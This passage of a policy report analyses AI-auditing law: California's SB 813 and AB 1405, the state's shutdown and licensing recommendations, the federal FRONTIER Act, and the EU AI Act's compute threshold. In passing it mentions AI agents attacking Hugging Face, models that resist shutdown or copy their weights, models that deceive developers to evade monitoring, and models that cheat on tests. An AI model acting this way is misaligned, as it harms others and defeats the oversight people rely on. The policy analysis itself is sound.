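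A small amendment could require the auditor to list every requirement the company removed or weakened during the year and say which of its models would have failed under the old version. This would take little extra work and would show readers whether a clean report reflected better conduct or an easier standard. Preventing companies from easing the standard would require a minimum they can't lower, which neither SB 53 nor SB 315 contains.

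### California's voluntary verifiers

Newsom signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a process for California's Government Operations Agency to designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

An organisation that wants to become an IVO must show the agency its qualifications and the benchmarks, measurements and methods it proposes to use. The agency considers whether the organisation has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. The agency can suspend or remove an IVO for reasons such as misleading statements, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. As in Illinois, the developer may pay the IVO, but the payment terms may not depend on the findings, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

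The law states explicitly that no developer has to use an IVO, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. An IVO also cannot make a developer change anything. Like Clark and Hadfield's private regulators, an IVO has government approval and paying clients, but it lacks the legal authority and guaranteed demand that were supposed to make their market work.

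The agency must "regularly" review its criteria and revise them as the technology develops. The law sets no interval, so the agency could update them every few months or leave them unchanged for years. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know which tests no longer work, but their employers will be the IVOs' customers. Hadfield and Clark made much the same complaint about private standards committees.

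Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and any changes to its funding or the information in its application. The funding disclosures could show that an IVO has come to depend on one client. The reports on methods will probably arrive too late to show whether tests are current. In early 2026, METR's enlarged set of tasks went from new to nearly saturated in about five weeks, but an IVO's first report is not due until at least twelve months after its designation.

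An earlier version of the bill included a more useful requirement that private certifiers tell the state each year whether existing tests and safeguards were adequate for observed and potential risks. The enacted version requires an IVO to summarise its methods but not to say whether they still work. An IVO has little reason to volunteer that its tests no longer work, because it sells them.

### California's register of auditors

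AB 1405, written by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covers audits of the controls and systems that a company needs to comply with California law. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out these audits, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The definition would probably cover a firm that checks whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework, but it might not cover an evaluator that only measures what a model can do.

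To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, its certifications, a description of up to 500 words, and a written procedure naming the standards it uses. The state publishes this information with a notice that it doesn't endorse the auditor, so registration is not evidence of quality. Auditors must report material changes within 90 days, whereas an IVO reports annually. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to correct the problem.

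California's independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. An auditor can't evaluate a system it helped design or operate, which would rule out the arrangement in Clark and Hadfield's drone example, where a regulator helps train a model and then tests it. Someone who has worked for a company on the matter being audited must wait twelve months before auditing that company. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

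The legislature weakened one rule before passing the law. Earlier versions barred auditors from taking a job with a client for twelve months after an audit. The enacted law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit. An auditor could finish the work one week and apply to the client the next, and may well have that in mind during the audit. The change is significant because frontier developers and evaluators hire from the same small group of specialists.

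A registered auditor's report must describe what the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in its access to evidence. These disclosures would have been valuable in several of METR's reviews, where developers limited the time or the material available. But the auditor gives the report to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

Running the register could be expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill. If fifty auditors registered and their fees covered the whole cost, each would pay between $100,000 and $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford this, but a new organisation with a few good engineers might not be able to. The state could avoid the problem by paying part of the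 cost.

### From a liability shield to a piece of evidence

SB 813 began as a much more ambitious bill. In one 2025 version, California's Attorney General would have designated private bodies as multistakeholder regulatory organisations for renewable three-year terms. To qualify, a body needed a plan to address dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI models that escape human control. It would have certified AI models and decertified any that failed its requirements, according to the official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

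If a model injured someone while it was certified, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. In April 2025, the law firm Pillsbury called this protection a "certification shield", but described it as an affirmative defence, in which the developer has to prove the facts it relies on.

This would have given developers a reason to pay for certification without the state requiring it. It would also have made lenient certifiers very attractive, because their certificates would have offered the same protection as those from strict ones. A certificate based on an old test would have kept protecting the developer until someone withdrew it. In both cases, the people harmed would have borne much of the loss, though they had no say in choosing the certifier.

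The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* reports that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California both opposed the bill, though businesses and the lawyers who sue them seldom agree on liability. Legislators had good reason to be careful about giving legal protection to the clients of a certifier that had sponsored the bill. Fathom's interest in the work doesn't make its proposal wrong, however, and Clark and Hadfield wanted people to found private regulators for profit.

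A later version of SB 813 would have set up a state commission to develop standards for auditors. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed a text that defined an "advanced safety standard". The enacted law has neither the commission nor the liability shield. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an auditor followed a standard identified under SB 813 is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A judge or jury can consider the audit and still find the developer at fault.

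That seems the better rule while the tests are so immature, because the other side can argue that a test was obsolete or that the auditor was too friendly. But it gives developers less reason to pay for an audit, and an audit that finds problems might even help plaintiffs who obtain it. Some developers may still want an IVO's approval to reassure customers or insurers, but those with something to hide can choose not to seek it.

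### Earlier deadlines

On 18 September 2026, nine days after signing the two laws, Governor Newsom moved up some of their deadlines in California's *Executive Order N-9-26*. The laws set only the latest dates allowed, so he could order the agency to finish sooner.

The table compares the dates with AI progress. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has recently doubled about every four months. If that continued, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(m/4) in m months. The figures in brackets give this projected growth from the day Newsom signed the laws.

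| Step | Latest date in the law | Date in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria for IVOs (SB 813) | 1 January 2028 (15 times) | 1 May 2027 (4 times) |
| Open the register of auditors (AB 1405) | 1 January 2029 (120 times) | 1 December 2027 (13 times) |
| Ban unregistered auditors (AB 1405) | 1 January 2029 (120 times) | Not changed |

The larger numbers are unreliable as forecasts because the doubling time could easily change over two years, but they show that the order made a real difference. Eight months is a short time to write licensing criteria, yet AI developers can release several models in that time. OpenAI went from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 Sol by June 2026.

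A criterion that forbids auditing one's own work will make as much sense in 2029 as it does now, but a list of approved tests written in early 2027 might be useless by the end of that year. The agency would therefore do better to judge how an applicant replaces its tests than to approve particular ones.

The May deadline applies only to publishing the criteria. Organisations then have to apply, and the agency has to review their applications, so the first IVO may not start work until well into the second half of 2027. Its first annual report would follow in late 2028 at the earliest.

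### The November 2026 recommendations

In his order, Newsom also asked the Government Operations Agency for advice on stronger laws, including whether large developers should have IVOs working inside their laboratories and whether IVOs should regularly check that developers can shut down their models. Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill that would have required audits and a shutdown mechanism.

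The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on it, including Gillian Hadfield, co-author of the original proposal for a regulatory market. The other three were Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich and Jason Goldman, who have all worked for or advised the federal government on technology. The report's recommendations would replace the voluntary system that Newsom signed into law ten weeks earlier.

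California would set baseline standards that companies must follow. Independent organisations would test and verify companies' work during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would license these organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

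A state baseline would address the problem of companies rewriting their own standards. OpenAI could still have dropped persuasion from its framework, but an IVO would have kept testing for it if the baseline had included it. The division of work also makes sense for keeping up with AI, because the state would set the requirements, which need public authority and change slowly, and the IVOs would choose and replace the tests. This works only if the baseline is fairly general, because IVOs would have to keep running any tests that officials wrote into it, even after those tests stopped being informative.

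According to Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and supports the plan, IVOs would have full access to the people and information they need, and the state would see their findings without redactions. This would be a large improvement on Illinois's law. Under the plan, state officials could have read the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November report, and they might notice when an evaluator had been too generous.

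Companies would have to prove that they comply, and if they couldn't, a court could stop further development of a model until they did. Wiblin says this isn't as radical as it sounds, because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for evaluators inside every frontier company. Putting the burden of proof on companies would matter most when evidence is missing, because a developer's poor records would count against it instead of making violations harder to prove, as they do under the usual rule.

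The plan gives the government more direct power than Hadfield and Clark's market does. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and could limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input. Companies would report every quarter what share of their computing power goes to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share. Private regulators would only support the state, for example by testing whether a shutdown would work if the model resisted it or had copied its weights elsewhere.

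### Who would choose the evaluator

The report suggests that California consider having officials assign evaluators to developers, which departs further from the original proposal than its other recommendations. Hadfield has therefore advised on a plan that would keep the licences and the duty to use a private body, but might end developers' choice of evaluator and the competition for clients that depends on it.

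The randomised experiment in Gujarat supports assigning auditors rather than letting companies choose them. Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", even though METR, the organisation he spoke for, doesn't take fees for this work. If evaluators were assigned, a developer couldn't punish a strict one by hiring another next time.

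Evaluators could still compete if the state assigned them to developers. The state could give more work to evaluators that find faults others have missed or that replace outdated tests promptly, so they would compete for the approval of officials instead of developers. Officials would then need to recognise a good evaluation, which is difficult because even specialists disagree about how to score a model that cheats. If officials rotated the work among licence holders instead, evaluators would have little reason to invest in better tests.

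The report also recommends a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public cloud service meant to widen access to computing power for AI. The surcharge wouldn't pay for oversight, and it could slightly discourage thorough testing. A hypothetical 10 percent surcharge would add $2.5 million to a $25 million evaluation but only $500,000 to a $5 million one. A levy based on a developer's revenue would raise the same money without adding to the price of longer evaluations.

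### Objections and obstacles

The report deals only with catastrophic risks and leaves out discrimination, job losses and harm to children's mental health. Its co-authors reply that testing models for other harms will be easier once credentialed auditors exist. That is plausible for discrimination, where an auditor can compare a system's decisions about different groups, but less so for job losses, which depend on what thousands of employers do with a model.

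In the Carnegie report, published eight days earlier, Singer and colleagues warn more generally that hasty rules can entrench bad policies. A compulsory baseline is easier to get wrong than a duty to disclose. However, the recent attacks by AI agents have made waiting for more evidence harder to defend, and Singer and colleagues themselves describe such risks as serious and documented. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. In that role he welcomed the state's report for moving the discussion of independent evaluation forward, according to CalMatters, but did not endorse every recommendation.

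Wiblin expects companies to challenge the new powers in court if they become law. They might argue that compulsory disclosures violate free speech, that California is regulating beyond its borders, or that an immediate shutdown order denies them due process. He also thinks the rules will be hard to draft. If the state caps the computing power used for AI research, for example, companies will have a reason to call that research something else.

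There aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every large developer in depth, and California would need to hire people who can set standards, license evaluators and act on their findings. The Federal Aviation Administration had the legal power to supervise Boeing but not enough inspectors to use it. California could repeat that mistake if legislators passed the recommendations without giving the agency more staff.

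Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and shutdown powers. When he welcomed the report, Becerra also mentioned standards and independent verification, but not the cap on recursive self-improvement, which Wiblin considers the most important part. Legislators can introduce new bills once they return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026.

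A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Legislators could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds majority in both houses, which Democrats have, though winning those votes might require weakening the bill. The governor could also call a special session, in which a simple majority is enough and the law takes effect about three months after the session ends. In each case, the agency would probably publish its criteria for voluntary IVOs in May 2027, while legislators were still deciding whether to make IVOs compulsory.

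## The federal FRONTIER Act and the dispute over letting developers choose their verifier

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest AI developers nationwide to hire a licensed verifier, which is part of what California's agency recommends. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. Each developer would choose and pay its own verifier. Critics think this would make verifiers lenient, and some would rather rely on compulsory insurance or a shared fund.

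### Who has to hire a verifier

The bill covers every developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It adds duties for large developers, defined as those that have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they did. These audits are much like the ones in Illinois.

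A very large developer is one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. It must also retain a licensed IVO. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that roughly five companies meet this definition.

The IVO judges whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough. If a developer dropped a hacking test from its framework, the yearly auditor would have no reason to object, but the IVO could call the new framework inadequate. The IVO also assesses models that the developer uses only internally. It reports to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, which gives the developer less chance to soften the report. If the IVO concludes that a new capability has invalidated an earlier finding, it must report this within seven days.

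The first report might arrive more than two years after the bill became law. The government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have to retain an IVO within a year of the first suitable one getting its licence. The first report could come six months after that. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow 64-fold in two years.

### A standard that weighs risks against benefits

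The bill sets one standard for every model. The model's safeguards must be adequate to ensure that its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. An incident counts only if the model contributed by helping with a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

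On the simplest reading, a model meets the standard if

B > p × L

where B is its expected benefit, p is the chance of a catastrophe and L is the loss if one happens. Take a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. A model with $20 billion in benefits could carry a risk of up to 2 percent, and a model with $200 billion in benefits could carry a risk of up to 20 percent. Congress would never have to rewrite this standard to keep up with AI, but it would allow more risk as models became more useful.

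The standard also compares totals, so if the second model had a 10 percent risk and a cheap safeguard would cut that to 1 percent, the model would still pass without the safeguard. The government could close this gap through its minimum requirements for frameworks, which it must review every year.

Hadfield and Clark wanted outcome goals that a government could check afterwards, such as an accident rate. Nobody can check this goal that way, because a year without a catastrophe is very little evidence about p. An IVO that wanted to please a client could also accept a generous estimate of the benefits, even if it used the right tests and reported the results honestly.

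The bill's definition is better designed in how it excludes information that people can already find in much the same form. The exclusion applies only if the source isn't another general-purpose AI model, so a developer can't use it by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same answers. If developers could do that, the accepted level of risk could rise with each release.

### How tests change and licences end

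A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and how it will update them as the technology changes. The Under Secretary would have to find that every element of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. The bill leaves it to later rules to explain how an organisation can show its independence when it has about five possible clients, all of them AI companies.

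An IVO could replace its tests without waiting for Congress, because they are in its plan and not in the statute. The bill doesn't settle whether the IVO would need official approval to do so. An IVO can lose its licence for departing from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, so a cautious one might seek approval first and keep running the old test while it waited. The rules could avoid this delay by letting IVOs change a test immediately and notify the government.

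The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence after finding that technology has made its methods obsolete, so an honest IVO could lose its business just for falling behind. This rule addresses outdated measurement directly, but the penalty may be too severe to use. If all the IVOs relied on similar tests, one advance in AI could make all those tests obsolete, and revoking every licence would leave developers with nobody to hire. An official who foresaw this would probably avoid making the finding. A warning with a deadline would be easier to use, and the bill gives the Under Secretary room to write one into the rules.

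An IVO can also lose its licence if its plan is misleading, if it is no longer independent, or if it verified models whose safeguards turn out to be inadequate. In the last case, it keeps its licence if it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. This rule resembles the vigilant pay in Bova and colleagues' model. Like that pay, it works only if the government discovers what the verifier missed.

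Losing its licence is nearly the only penalty an IVO faces. The bill protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO at all. Some protection is reasonable, since few organisations would assess a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them, but the bill goes much further than a cap on damages would.

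The bill's compute threshold could also go out of date. The Under Secretary must review it at least every two years but can only raise it, so lowering it would take another act of Congress. If better training methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that needs slightly more than 10^26 operations today would need about a quarter of that in two years. The bill would no longer cover it, although it would be just as dangerous.

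### What the government could do before a disaster

The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, including to reproduce an IVO's findings. This would allow the kind of recheck that exposed false reports in Gujarat, especially if a different IVO did the work. But the bill doesn't require rechecks or specify who would choose or pay the second IVO.

The Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that finds such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that the evidence supports the order, whereas California's plan would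 put the burden of proof on the company.

These powers leave a wide gap between an inadequate safeguard and an imminent catastrophe. A developer must answer an IVO's recommendations in writing within 14 days, and the IVO then gives its opinion of the answer, but the bill doesn't clearly require the developer to follow the recommendations. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that sponsored California's SB 813, praised the bill but asked Congress for more tools to make companies fix known problems early. One such tool would be a daily fine for ignoring a recommendation that the Under Secretary had endorsed.

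Representative Ted Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security a separate shutdown power. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers only systems offered to outsiders and incidents outside structured testing, but the attack began inside a test of an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act would handle this case better because it covers internal use.

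### From the June draft to a November rewrite

Seven weeks before the bill, Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It had essentially the same standard for catastrophic risk as the bill. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it also required large developers to retain licensed IVOs. IAPP's *A view from DC* adds that the draft would have required audits twice a year and already protected IVOs from liability. The table lists the main differences between the draft and the bill.

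| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses IVOs | Director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who must retain an IVO | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Failure of a model's safeguards | Counts as a critical safety incident | Doesn't count by itself |
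| Limits on state laws | Three years unless renewed | No end date |

*Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes one change in the bill, which now applies its basic duties to anyone above the compute threshold. The draft exempted developers with little revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could have trained frontier models without any obligations to the government.

The change to incident reporting is harder to judge. Safeguard failures are near misses, and a regulator could learn a lot from them. But people often get past AI models' safeguards, and reporting every case might have made the serious ones harder to find. The bill instead added cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk.

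As introduced, the bill would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as the clause's targets. The bill does not delay the start of this clause, but it gives developers a year to publish their frameworks, so state duties could disappear well before federal ones replaced them. States would also be unable to respond when the federal rules fell behind. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia made that objection to a three-year limit on state laws, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI," as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

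The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could get a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Her version would let states keep stricter laws and would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. She has published a summary of her version but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

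The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, but President Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry. Fiefia wasn't confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

Existing measures require much less of developers. Virginia has told a state commission to study IVOs, which places no duty on developers. Connecticut's pilot lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs. According to LawAI, their certificates would help companies in court without fully shielding them from liability, which gives companies an incentive to seek certification. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that calls for both internal and external auditors to assess safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia,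 Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary.

### The case for competing verifiers

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that legislators should set a public goal and let several licensed organisations compete to check whether developers meet it, rather than try to write perfect, fixed rules, because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. Fathom likes the FRONTIER Act because it has a single standard, leaves the choice of tests out of the statute, lets verifiers improve their methods, and allows the government to revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails in practice. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, similarly argues that licensing verifiers keeps the law flexible as AI changes.

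The other main argument in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* is that the company building a system, the organisation testing it and the body setting the standard should all be separate. Fathom takes no donations from AI companies, but the company building a system would still pay the organisation testing it.

The argument about test methods is stronger, because METR replaced or enlarged its tests several times between early 2025 and late 2026, and a statute that named the first version would have been useless within about a year. Competition is a less convincing reason to expect good tests. A better test might find more problems, and a developer has little reason to pay extra for one if another verifier's certificate satisfies the same law. Freedman wants verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes, but the FRONTIER Act shields them from most lawsuits, and catastrophes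 are too rare to show which verifier is doing well.

### Scholl's objections

Keller Scholl, a policy analyst, answered an article by Freedman in the publication Transformer. His main objection is that verifiers who depend on developers for payment would do the minimum the government requires and compete to be fast and cheap. Customers might not object. Someone buying a building wants it to meet the fire code because they would suffer in a fire, but someone buying an AI service may see light testing as a sign that the developer has concentrated on useful features. Most of the people a catastrophe would hurt also aren't customers.

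Scholl also thinks penalties come too late. Before 2008, a rating agency that turned down business lost market share immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings were about a decade away and never large enough to threaten its survival. Governments may also spare a firm they need. Scholl points out that they have avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few, and that the fine for FTX's accountants was only $745,000.

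An invented example shows how much the delay matters. Suppose leniency earns an IVO an extra $5 million in profit a year until the government notices and revokes its licence, which is worth $30 million. Suppose also that the IVO discounts future money at 10 percent a year, so that $1.10 a year from now is worth $1 today. If the government acts after one year, the extra profit is worth $4.5 million today and the lost licence $27 million, so leniency loses money. If it acts after ten years, the profit is worth about $31 million and the licence $12 million. Leniency becomes profitable when discovery takes longer than about five years.

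If officials used the FRONTIER Act's six-monthly reports and extra assessments, they could discover problems well within five years. The bill differs from the version Scholl criticised, in which developers opted in to gain legal protection. The biggest developers would have to hire an IVO, though they could still choose a lenient one.

Hadfield expects a private regulator to stay honest under the threat of losing all its business. Scholl's point about timing is a good response, since that threat is only as strong as the government's chance of catching the regulator soon. He also notes that Hadfield and Clark's regulators could penalize a client without dropping it and losing the fee, a power that Fathom's version lacks.

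Freedman suggested that verifiers could keep the facts about AI safety separate from political choices. Scholl replied that the evidence that vaccines are safe hasn't kept them out of politics. Scholl's objection applies to the FRONTIER Act because the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, would choose the official who licenses verifiers.

Other critics are more worried about measurement. A reader who commented on Scholl's article argued that even an auditor with no reason to be lenient can inspect only part of what happens inside a model, whereas the rating agencies could read all the loan data. Nat Purser, of a research institute that supports compulsory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, wants legislators to define what an audit would measure before they require one, and suggests using established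 standards bodies. His request is reasonable, but those bodies can take years to agree, and models might already be getting near-perfect scores on an approved test by the time anyone used it.

### Making insurers pay for mistakes

LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, shares Scholl's concern about payment. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that whoever judges the risk loses money if they misjudge it. An insurer that charged too little to cover a dangerous model would have to pay the claims, so it would have reason to demand good safeguards and charge careless developers more. The FRONTIER Act does nearly the opposite by protecting IVOs from lawsuits.

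Insurers usually set prices from past losses, but frontier AI has had no catastrophes. As calculated earlier, ten model-years without one can't rule out a yearly risk of 26 percent. To break even on a $1 billion policy, an insurer would have to charge $260 million a year if that were the true risk, but only $1 million if the risk were 0.1 percent. The record alone can't show which price is closer to correct, so the insurer would have to rely on experts and on the same pre-release tests an IVO would use. If those tests were out of date, the insurer would misjudge the risk too, even though it would be trying to get it right.

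The policy also limits an insurer's losses. If an attack did $100 billion in damage and the developer had $1 billion in cover, the insurer would pay 1 percent of the damage. It would care whether an attack happened but have no financial reason to pay for measures that would halve the damage. It would also pay only if a court held the developer responsible, and responsibility could be hard to prove when a criminal had used several AI models.

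Insurers could probably update their terms faster than a government can change a rule. They can change a price or condition whenever a policy is renewed, and a policy could require the developer to report each new model before releasing it. The best evidence is that the insurer-funded IIHS updated its crash test before the government did, but that still took years, even with thousands of real crashes to study.

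Competition could make insurers less careful too. An insurer that asked few questions and charged little would win clients from a careful one, and would look just as successful in each year without a catastrophe. Any penalty, like an IVO's loss of its licence, might come years later. Government supervisors could require the insurer to hold more capital, but they would have to estimate the same unknown risk.

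Insurance looks more promising for smaller and more frequent losses, such as break-ins by AI agents at other companies. Insurers could learn from those claims which safeguards worked. For catastrophes, insurance might be most useful for choosing the IVO. If the insurer, rather than the developer, hired the IVO, a lenient report would cost the IVO's client money, so the IVO would have a reason to be strict even while catastrophes remained hard to price.

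### Paying assessors from a shared fund

Caroline Siegel-Singh has suggested a fund that companies and governments both pay into, which would also address how verifiers are paid. The FRONTIER Act already requires large developers to pay a fee that covers the government's cost of registering them. Congress could extend this fee to pay for assessments.

A fund wouldn't help much if developers still chose their IVOs. A lenient IVO would attract more clients and so receive more from the fund, just as it would with direct fees. Someone else has to choose the IVO, as in the Gujarat experiment. Scholl objects that random assignment removes the competition that was supposed to produce better tests.

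Congress could avoid part of this trade-off by using both methods. Each developer would choose its regular IVO, and the fund would pay a second one, chosen by the Under Secretary, to repeat some of the work. If a second assessment cost $25 million, annual assessments of the five largest developers would cost $125 million a year. Each company's share over three years would be $75 million, less than 1 percent of the AI spending that puts it in the top group. Regular IVOs would still compete for developers' business, but a lenient one could expect the second IVO to contradict its findings within months.

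If both IVOs used the same outdated tests, the second would miss the same dangers as the first. The fund could therefore also pay for new tests, which an IVO has little reason to develop if its rivals can copy them. Five percent of $125 million would be about $6 million a year. At the rate METR has assumed for skilled work, that would pay for about twenty attempts by human experts at tasks that take a working year.

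## How public rules keep up under the EU AI Act and Chinese test standards

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models. Developers don't pay the AI Office and can't leave it for a gentler regulator, so it avoids the main source of leniency among rating agencies and Gujarat's audit firms. Its rules can still go out of date, and some parts of the Act have aged much faster than others.

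The EU AI Act's outcome goal has kept up best. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among these harms. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the list already covered the attack, whereas California had to reconsider what counts as an incident under SB 53. But the goal has lasted partly because it is vague. The Act sets no maximum level of risk, so nobody can check afterwards whether a developer has exceeded it.

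### The compute threshold

Article 51 of the Act, as published on ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of its capabilities, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

*Training Compute Thresholds* supports counting the operations used to train a model because the count rises with the model's capabilities and risks, outsiders can verify it, and it is available before there is a model to test. Because the count is available early, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, would have developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to a training run. But *Training Compute Thresholds* calls computation an imperfect proxy for risk and recommends it only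 as a first filter.

A growing number of models exceed the EU AI Act's training compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that about 30 public models were above it in April 2025 and forecast 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 103 to 306. Many of those will be well behind the best models at the time.

At the same time, better training methods let capable models slip under the line, as they could under the FRONTIER Act. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites an estimate that the cost of matching GPT-4 falls about fourfold a year, through better methods and cheaper chips. Only better methods reduce the number of operations, so suppose they cut it to a third each year. A developer trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, four times the threshold. The time until somebody can build an equally capable model below the line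 is

log(4) / log(3) ≈ 1.3 years

After two years, the equivalent model needs about 4.4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the threshold.

Computation at run time adds to the problem. A model can produce better answers by working longer on each question, and Ord suggests as a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in this computation is worth about a fivefold increase in training computation. On that rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations would perform like one trained with 10^25 if it used about 27 times as much computation per task. With 10,000 times as much, it would come close to a model trained with 10^27.

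Ord's example is hypothetical, and many techniques stop helping long before a factor of 10,000. The gains are also largest where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. An attacker must pay for the extra computation on every task, which limits how widely anyone could use such a model. Still, someone planning a single serious cyberattack might need it for only a few tasks. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the threshold rules it compared imposes duties based on run-time computation. A developer can also stay under the threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones.

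The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act under powers the original law gave it. Parliament and the member states then have three months to object. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission was due to brief member states on its plans that September. The Commission still hadn't committed to an update by the following April, when *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described the threshold as a relic of 2023 that tens of models would soon pass. It was still 10^25 in September 2026. The Commission had time to complete a delegated act by then, so slow procedure doesn't explain why the threshold hadn't changed.

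A more likely explanation is that the two errors need opposite corrections. France and Germany want a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 operations. On the forecast above, that would roughly halve the number of models covered in 2028. But the model in the example, with its 4 × 10^25 operations, would then be below the threshold from the day its developer finished it.

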